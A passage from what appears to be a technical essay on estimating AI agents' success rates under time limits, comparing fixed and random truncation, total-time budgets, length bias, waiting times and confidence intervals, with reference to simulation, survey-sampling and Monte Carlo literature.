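| 2,260 hours | 0.120 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 hours | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

Of the three limits, the 100-minute limit is best for budgets up to about 31 hours, and the 1,000-minute limit is best for budgets between about 31 and 2,260 hours. The random limit is best above that, but an evaluator could instead choose a longer fixed limit. If the evaluator knew the tail and picked the best fixed limit for each budget, the random limit would not match it until the budget reached about 20,000 hours, where the best fixed limit is about eight days.

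As agent time increases, the random limit eventually gives a lower mean squared error than the best fixed limit. Its error falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in agent time, while the error under the best fixed limit falls by a factor of only 6.7, because some of the extra time has to go into longer runs. In this example, the best fixed limit grows about fourfold for every tenfold increase in agent time.

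Fox and Glynn found the same pattern for the total future cost of running a queue, with later costs counting for less: random truncation is more accurate than fixed truncation when the budget is large enough, but fixed truncation may be more accurate at modest budgets. Across five combinations of budget, discount rate and service time, the fixed cutoff had the lower mean squared error in four, by factors of 1.3 to 60, and a slightly higher one in the fifth. Their random cutoff followed a simple exponential distribution with no guaranteed minimum, so a better choice might have reduced the gap. Their analysis suggests that an evaluator who has to guess a fixed limit is better off guessing too long than too short. In their setting, a cutoff that is too long by a constant factor raises the variance by that factor, while one that is too short leaves a bias that eventually dominates the error.

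Cui and colleagues prove that fixed truncation also beats the best random truncation whenever the average length allowed per simulation is small enough, however little the user cares about variance. To stay unbiased with a short average length, the random method has to make long simulations extremely rare and give them enormous weights.

Mean squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, which doesn't suit safety evaluators, for whom an underestimate is worse. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (Glynn and Whitt, 1992) proposes a broader measure that includes the consequences of acting on the estimate as well as the resources used to obtain it. Under such a measure, a safety evaluator might switch to random limits at a smaller budget than the table suggests. But the measure is often hard to apply, and here someone would have to quantify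 the harm of missing a danger.

### Following up some of the timeouts

Random limits can also reduce the cost of a fixed target. Suppose the evaluator wants the success rate within L = 1,000 minutes and continues each run that reaches 100 minutes with probability g. Let a be the share of all runs that succeed between 100 and 1,000 minutes, c₀ the average minutes per run before the 100-minute mark, and c₁ the extra minutes per run if every timeout continues to L. The product of variance and compute is smallest at

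g = √( a × c₀ / ((p_b − p_L²) × c₁) ),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the worked example, a is 0.096, c₀ is 58 and c₁ is 106. With p_b = 0.48 and p_L = 0.576, the best g is about 0.6.

Following up 60% of timeouts takes about 6% less agent time than following up all of them, for the same precision. The saving is small because a fair share of timeouts here, 30%, succeed by 1,000 minutes if left running. Letting G fall smoothly as t^(−1/2) between 100 and 1,000 minutes saves more, about 12%.

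If the evaluator continues a fixed share of the timeouts instead of deciding each one at random, the best share falls to about 45% and the saving rises to 14%. Vihola proves a stronger result for sums of differences. Under general conditions, if the random draws are spread evenly, their extra variance over multilevel Monte Carlo, which fixes the number of samples at each level of accuracy in advance, becomes negligible as the sample grows. Multilevel Monte Carlo also uses few of the samples that take the most compute, so this result does not mean that an evaluator can skip most long runs without adding variance.

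Random follow-up saves much more when late successes are rare and early ones are common. If runs took as long as before but only 1% succeeded between 100 and 1,000 minutes, the best g would be 0.15 and the saving about 45%. The Cybench tests by Seah and colleagues may have been such a case, since doubling the token limit hardly changed model E's score. Continuing a random subset of the timed-out runs could have shown this with fewer tokens.

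If no run succeeds within the first 100 minutes, p_b is 0 and the best choice is to continue every run. Stopping some of them loses information about the only successes, after the evaluator has already spent 100 minutes on each run. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar extreme case for simulated agents, in which shortening any runs uses the budget poorly. The paper argues that a schedule fixed in advance can't adapt to such differences between problems. An evaluator could use a pilot experiment to choose g, as long as they choose it before the coin tosses it applies to.

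### Waiting for the slowest run

Total agent time determines most of the cost, but an evaluator who starts all the runs at once has to wait for the slowest. With an uncapped random limit, the chance that a run is still going at time t is P(T > t) × G(t), which falls as t^(−1.2) in the worked example. The slowest of 100 parallel runs takes a median of about 40 hours, and in one batch in ten it takes more than eight days.

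| Limit | Median wait, 100 runs | Median wait, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 100 min | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Random, capped at 1,000 min | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Random, no cap | about 40 hours | 11.5 days |
| None | 16.6 days | 443 days |

More machines can't shorten this wait, because an agent has to finish one step before it can take the next. Together, the 100 runs use about 362 hours of agent time on average, so a hundred machines would finish in under four hours if they could share the work evenly. They typically need 40 hours, and most of them are idle for most of that time.

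Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2024) show in *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* that how well unbiased methods suit parallel computers depends on the tail of the computing time. Each machine can produce its own estimate, and averaging the estimates reduces the error, but the average can't be taken until the slowest machine finishes. If the tail is a power law with exponent γ, the slowest of n computations takes a time proportional to n^(1/γ). With γ = 1.2, ten times as many runs means waiting 6.8 times as long.

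With a light tail, the wait grows only with the logarithm of n. If half the remaining runs ended every 43 minutes, starting ten times as many runs would add less than two and a half hours to the wait. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017) also finds logarithmic growth for its simulations under a light-tail assumption. This helps explain why unbiased methods can work well on parallel machines in statistics but still be slow for agents.

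Random limits can take much longer to finish than a fixed limit of equal accuracy. Suppose the evaluator wants a typical error of 0.02, including bias. A fixed limit of 2,100 minutes needs about 1,220 runs and 4,400 hours of agent time, and with enough machines every run finishes within 35 hours. The random limit needs about 1,350 runs and 4,900 hours, and the slowest run takes a median of 15 days. But choosing the 2,100-minute limit requires knowing how heavy the tail is. The random limit gives an unbiased estimate without that knowledge, though predicting its error still requires some of it.

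Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators who lose patience and stop long runs early usually bring the bias back. Of 100 runs under the random limit, an average of 1.3 are still going after 24 hours. If the evaluator stops them and scores them 0, the estimate averages 0.581 instead of 0.600. A single run can shift the estimate this much because a success after 24 hours is counted almost four times.

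Giving up is safer if the evaluator sets the cutoff in advance and reports the result as "success within 24 hours". Wang and colleagues analyse a version of randomized multilevel Monte Carlo with such a cutoff. The cutoff introduces a small, controlled bias but shortens the wait, and total compute grows at the same rate as without it. In the worked example, capping the random limit at 1,000 minutes cuts the wait from about 40 hours to 17. The capped version has the same bias as a fixed 1,000-minute limit but uses less compute, and its error is smaller than the uncapped version's up to about 2,400 hours of agent time.

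### Confidence intervals with a few large weights

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the evaluator calculates the standard error from the spread of the scores. The interval is reliable if the sample's spread is close to the true spread and the estimate roughly follows a bell curve. Both assumptions can fail when a few large weights account for much of the variance.

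In the worked example, successes after 2,500 minutes have weights above 5. Scoring them all 0 would reduce the variance per run from 0.54 to 0.33. However, 86% of batches of 100 runs contain none of these successes, so in most batches the estimate looks more precise than it is and tends to be slightly too low.

The error can be much worse on hard tasks. Suppose an agent reaches the 100-minute limit on every run, and 5% of its runs would succeed if continued. The evaluator makes 100 runs and continues each with probability 1/10. Each observed success counts ten times, but 61% of such batches contain no observed success. Every score in these batches is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 39% of the time.

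A binomial calculation gives a more sensible answer here. If exactly ten runs continued and none succeeded, the evaluator can treat them as a sample of ten from the timeouts. A success rate of 26% would still produce ten failures about one time in 20 (0.74^10 is 0.05), so the data rule out only rates above 26%. There is no equally simple calculation for several checkpoints or a smooth G.

More runs solve the problem if the variance is finite, but many may be necessary. Fox and Glynn warn that intervals based on large-sample theory may need a lot of computation before they contain the true value as often as they should. If the variance is infinite, even an enormous sample is not enough. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, study this for the weighted averages that economists use when some outcomes are missing. If the exponent that describes the tail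 of the weighted scores is at least 2, the average follows a bell curve in large samples, but if it is below 2, the average converges more slowly and generally follows a skewed distribution.

For a random limit, this exponent is 1 + α/β, and it must exceed 2 for the variance to be finite. In the worked example it is 2.4, which is only slightly above that threshold. If the true α were 0.4 and the evaluator still used β = 0.5, the exponent would be 1.8 and the variance would be infinite. The evaluator might not notice, because the variance computed from any sample is finite and the software would still report a confidence interval.

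The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, doesn't fix this. Ma and Wang note that the standard version fails when the variance is infinite. Even when the variance is finite, resampling can't produce a large weight that the original sample lacks. They recommend subsampling instead, which recalculates the estimate and its standard error on many smaller subsets of the data to see how the error varies. Subsampling adapts to skewed distributions and unknown rates of convergence, but it still needs enough data to include the large weights.

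Analysts often drop the observations with the largest weights. With agent runs, this removes the late successes that the random limit was meant to recover, so the estimate becomes too low again. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) shows that when the variance is infinite and the scores are lopsided, this bias outweighs the random error in large samples unless the analyst corrects for it. Weighted success scores are lopsided because they can be very large but never negative. The correction relies on assumptions about the tail, which random limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

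Ma and Wang say that excluding all weights above a fixed threshold restores the bell curve, but is hard to justify unless the analyst reinterprets the result. For agents, the result is simple to reinterpret if the evaluator sets the threshold before the test. With a longest limit of 1,000 minutes, no weight in the worked example exceeds 3.2, and the interval describes success within 1,000 minutes. An ordinary interval is then reasonable once the sample contains a few dozen late successes, which would take around 500 runs at about 6.5 late successes per 100 runs.

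## What if the limit falls on a machine's total time instead of each run?

An evaluator can also give a machine a fixed total time t and no limit per run. The machine repeats one task, starting a new run whenever the last one ends, and the evaluator averages the runs that finished by the deadline. No run is scored as a timeout, but one is nearly always in progress at the deadline, and the evaluator discards it.

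Long runs are the most likely to be lost this way. Murray, Singh and colleagues (2016) call this effect length bias in *Anytime Monte Carlo*. In their simulations, a state that takes twice as long to process is twice as likely to be the one interrupted, relative to how often it occurs.

### The size of the bias

In *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations*, Glynn and Heidelberger (1990) studied this problem for simulations of any kind. They started from an exact formula for a machine with total time t. If a machine that finishes no run scores 0, the expected average score of its finished runs equals the success rate of a single run with a limit of t.

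To see why, suppose that exactly k runs finished. This happens when the first k lengths add up to at most t and the next run takes the total past t. Swapping the order of the first k runs changes neither condition, so every order is equally likely. (Statisticians call such runs exchangeable.) Run 1 is therefore as likely to be a success as any other finished run, and the expected average of the k runs equals the expected score of run 1. This holds for every k from 1 upwards, and at least one run finishes exactly when run 1 does, so

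expected average = P(run 1 succeeds and T₁ ≤ t) = p_t.

In the worked example, the success rate averages 0.576 when a machine has 1,000 minutes and no limit per run. If the evaluator divides that time into ten 100-minute slots, with one run in each, the average is 0.48. The average is still 0.48 if each run has a 100-minute limit but the next one starts as soon as the last one ends, because the proof also applies to run lengths shortened by the limit.

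The proof assumes that every run starts afresh. If the agent keeps notes from one run to the next, the later runs differ from the first, so we can't swap them.

The smaller bias comes with more variance. The machine without a limit per run finishes about 6.7 runs on average, while the ten slots always give ten scores. On 6.4% of machines, the first run is still going after 1,000 minutes and the score is 0. The typical random error of one machine's average is about 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the ten slots. With a single machine, the slots therefore have the lower mean squared error despite their bias of 12 points. The two designs are about equal with four machines, and having no limit per run is better with more than four.

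In the light-tailed version of the example, which has an exponential tail, the bias at 1,000 minutes would be less than one in a million. Glynn and Heidelberger showed that the bias shrinks faster than 1/t if the mean run length is finite, but the worked example's mean is infinite.

### Letting the first run finish

The formula also suggests a way to remove the bias. If no run has finished by t, the evaluator lets the first run finish and uses its result. Otherwise, the machine stops at t as before. The two cases contribute

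at least one run finished by t: P(run 1 succeeds and T₁ ≤ t)

no run finished by t: P(run 1 succeeds and T₁ > t),

which add up to p.

The machine has to finish that same run. Starting again after a timeout, as Huang and colleagues do, keeps the bias.

Letting the run in progress finish on every machine introduces a different bias. The extra run tends to be long, so long runs count too much. Glynn and Heidelberger show that this bias is of order 1/t, which is worse than discarding the last run when the mean is finite.

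Suppose half of an agent's runs take one hour, the other half take three, and each machine has 90 minutes in total. The true success rate is 0.50 if all the fast runs succeed and all the slow ones fail, and it is also 0.50 if the reverse happens.

| Rule | Expected score if slow runs fail | Expected score if slow runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Average each machine's finished runs, or score 0 if there are none | 0.50 | 0.00 |
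| Always let the run in progress finish, then average | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Let the run in progress finish only if it is the first | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a rule like the one in the second row. Each task has a total running time, such as 1,200 seconds. A continuation that is already running when the time is up may finish, but later ones don't count. These continuations are attempts to rescue one piece of work, not independent runs to average, so the size of the bias for independent runs doesn't apply to them.

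Finishing the first run can take very long. The expected overrun per machine is

∫ from t to ∞ of P(T > x) dx,

which is infinite if α is at most 1, as in the worked example. If α were 2 and the same 6.4% of machines ran past 1,000 minutes, the average overrun per machine would be only 64 minutes.

In practice, the evaluator has to set a longest limit L for the first run, as with random limits. With L = 10,000 minutes, machines in the worked example overrun by 211 minutes on average, and the estimate averages 0.595, which is the success rate within L.

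### Many machines with one deadline

Glynn and Heidelberger show in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (1991) that adding machines can't make up for a short deadline unless run lengths are bounded. No estimate that uses only what happened before a fixed deadline converges to the right answer for every possible simulation, for the same reason that p can't be estimated from runs that are all stopped at b. At least some machines must be allowed to continue past the deadline.

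In the worked example, the bias is as large as the typical random error with about 140 machines, and larger with more.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator combines results from different machines. Pooling all the finished runs and dividing the successes by the total gives more weight to machines that happened to have short runs. In the small example, when slow runs fail, every finished run is a success, so the pooled rate is 1.00 instead of 0.50. In the worked example, the pooled rate approaches about 0.63, which is higher than p, while the average of the machines' own averages approaches 0.576. If every machine finishes its run in progress, the pooled rate does converge to p, even though each machine's own average is then biased.

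The evaluator can let only a fraction of the machines overrun, if it chooses them in advance. The average over all machines already estimates p_t correctly, so only the late successes are missing, and these can be estimated from that fraction. If a quarter of the machines may continue, each late success on one of them counts four times.

This is almost the same as the coin toss at 100 minutes that introduced random limits, except that the evaluator tosses the coin before the start and only for each machine's first run. Glynn and Heidelberger warn that the choice must be made in advance. Waiting to see which unfinished runs complete soonest and using those would bring the bias back.

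Suppose the evaluator has 100 machines with 1,000 minutes each and a longest limit of 10,000 minutes. If all 100 may continue past 1,000 minutes, about 6.4 do, and the typical error is 0.027. If only 25 may continue, about 1.6 do, and the error rises to 0.036. Glynn and Heidelberger recommend preselecting a fixed fraction, because the theoretically smallest fraction depends on features of the tail that are hard to know in practice. They expect this to increase variance only modestly unless t is short compared with the runs or the fraction is close to zero.

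A random limit for each run uses agent time better here. For the success rate within 10,000 minutes, the product of variance and agent time is about 90 if every machine may continue, almost the same as with a fixed limit of 10,000 minutes per run. With the smooth random limit from earlier, capped at 10,000 minutes, the product is 58. The random limit stops many of the slow runs early, while the total-time design lets every run that isn't interrupted take as long as it needs. However, the total-time design frees most machines at a known time.

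### How unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo handles deadlines

Statisticians face the same problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a complicated probability distribution by taking many random steps. The results depend on the starting point, so an average over a fixed number of steps is biased. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, by Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, removes this bias by running two linked chains until they meet and using the differences between them as a correction. The chains meet after a random number of steps, so each estimate takes a random amount of time.

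If the machines have a deadline, Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé use Glynn and Heidelberger's rule. Each machine averages the estimates it has finished, and a machine that has finished none by the deadline keeps running until it completes one, so the final answer may be late. They calculate the confidence interval from the spread between machines, treating each machine's average as one observation. An evaluator should do the same with agents, because the runs on one machine share a deadline and are not independent once we know how many finished.

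A hard deadline is less of a problem in work on coupled Markov chains than in agent evaluation. That work assumes that the time until the chains meet has a light tail, so the bias from stopping at time t quickly becomes negligible as t grows.

Murray and colleagues have another solution if a machine must stop at once and only the current state of each chain is needed. The machine works on several chains in turn and discards the one in progress at the deadline. The others are waiting their turn, so their states don't depend on how long the interrupted step takes. This doesn't work for agents, because an unfinished run has no outcome, while a chain has a usable state after every step.

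In *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Atchadé and Jacob (2024) warn against the related shortcut of starting many more estimates than necessary and keeping the first ones to finish. For example, if an evaluator starts 1,000 runs of the worked example at once and keeps the first 100 that finish, all 100 will be successes, because no failed run ends before 37 minutes.

This bias arises when developers train agents on whichever runs finish first. According to the *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) report, short outputs dominate the first training batches, and the developers can discard some of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several batches' worth of runs before the first update, so that long runs have time to finish. *RollPacker* (2025) moves slow prompts to separate rounds instead of dropping them, and argues that this leaves the overall sample unchanged.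 That is plausible for the prompts, but in its short rounds *RollPacker* also starts 25% more responses per prompt than it needs and keeps the first to finish, which favours short responses.

### Many tasks and few runs of each

A total-time limit works best when the machine can repeat one task many times. Benchmarks usually have many tasks and a few runs of each, and dividing the time between them brings back the original bias. If 1,000 minutes are split evenly across ten tasks like the one in the worked example, each task gets 100 minutes and the expected score is 0.48 again.

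The evaluator could instead let one machine work through the tasks until its time is up. If the order is fixed, tasks at the end of the list may never start. A random order makes the runs exchangeable, so the formula applies again and the expected average is the benchmark's average success rate within the full 1,000 minutes. But each machine then covers only a few tasks, so the average is noisy and the evaluator learns little about any single task.

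Survey statisticians studied this design first. Pathak (1976), in *Unbiased Estimation in Fixed Cost Sequential Sampling Schemes*, considered surveys that examine one unit after another until the money runs out, without knowing in advance what each unit will cost. Gamrot (2011), in *On Some Modification of the Sum-Quota Sampling Scheme*, simulated a population of 40 units that cost 1 to 40 each, with a budget of 80. When Gamrot discarded the unit that exceeded the budget, expensive units entered the sample less often. When Gamrot drew the units in pairs and kept the pair that exceeded the budget, the units' chances of selection were nearly equal and rose slightly with cost.

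Gamrot then corrected for the unequal chances by estimating them in repeated simulations and weighting each unit accordingly. On data from 695 Polish farms, the remaining bias was at most 0.05%. The simulations were possible because the cost of every farm was known from its area. An evaluator doesn't know how long the unfinished tasks would have taken, so they can't simulate the chances this way.

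Giving each task its own machine time avoids some of these problems, but the evaluator still has to choose how to weight the tasks. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes per run on an easy task and succeeds 90% of the time, and takes 100 minutes per run on a hard one and succeeds 30% of the time. With 1,000 minutes for each task, it makes 100 runs of the easy task and 10 of the hard one. Pooling all the runs gives a success rate of about 85%, while averaging the two tasks' success rates gives 60%. *Async-RBench* (2026) avoids this by averaging the runs within each task, then weighting all 200 tasks equally. For confidence intervals, *AOS-Bench* (2026) resamples whole workloads and keeps their repeats together, since repeats of one workload are not independent samples.

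Tasks without a single finished run are the hardest to handle. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, each agent configuration had five runs per task, with a limit on each run. On an RNA-folding task, 72% of configurations had both finished and unfinished runs, and 6.7% had no finished runs. That last group has nothing to average, and leaving such cases out of a benchmark causes the same kind of bias as leaving out timeouts. Letting the first run of each such task finish would remove the bias, but then the benchmark couldn't end until its slowest task did.

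If there is enough time, it is simpler to fix the number of runs and finish them all. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a block of 4,620 agent runs that finished about two hours before its overall cut-off. Interruptions stopped 24 runs, and the evaluators repeated each once. The interrupted runs were probably longer than average, so replacing them could introduce some length bias, but 24 runs can't change the overall success rate by more than about half a percentage point.
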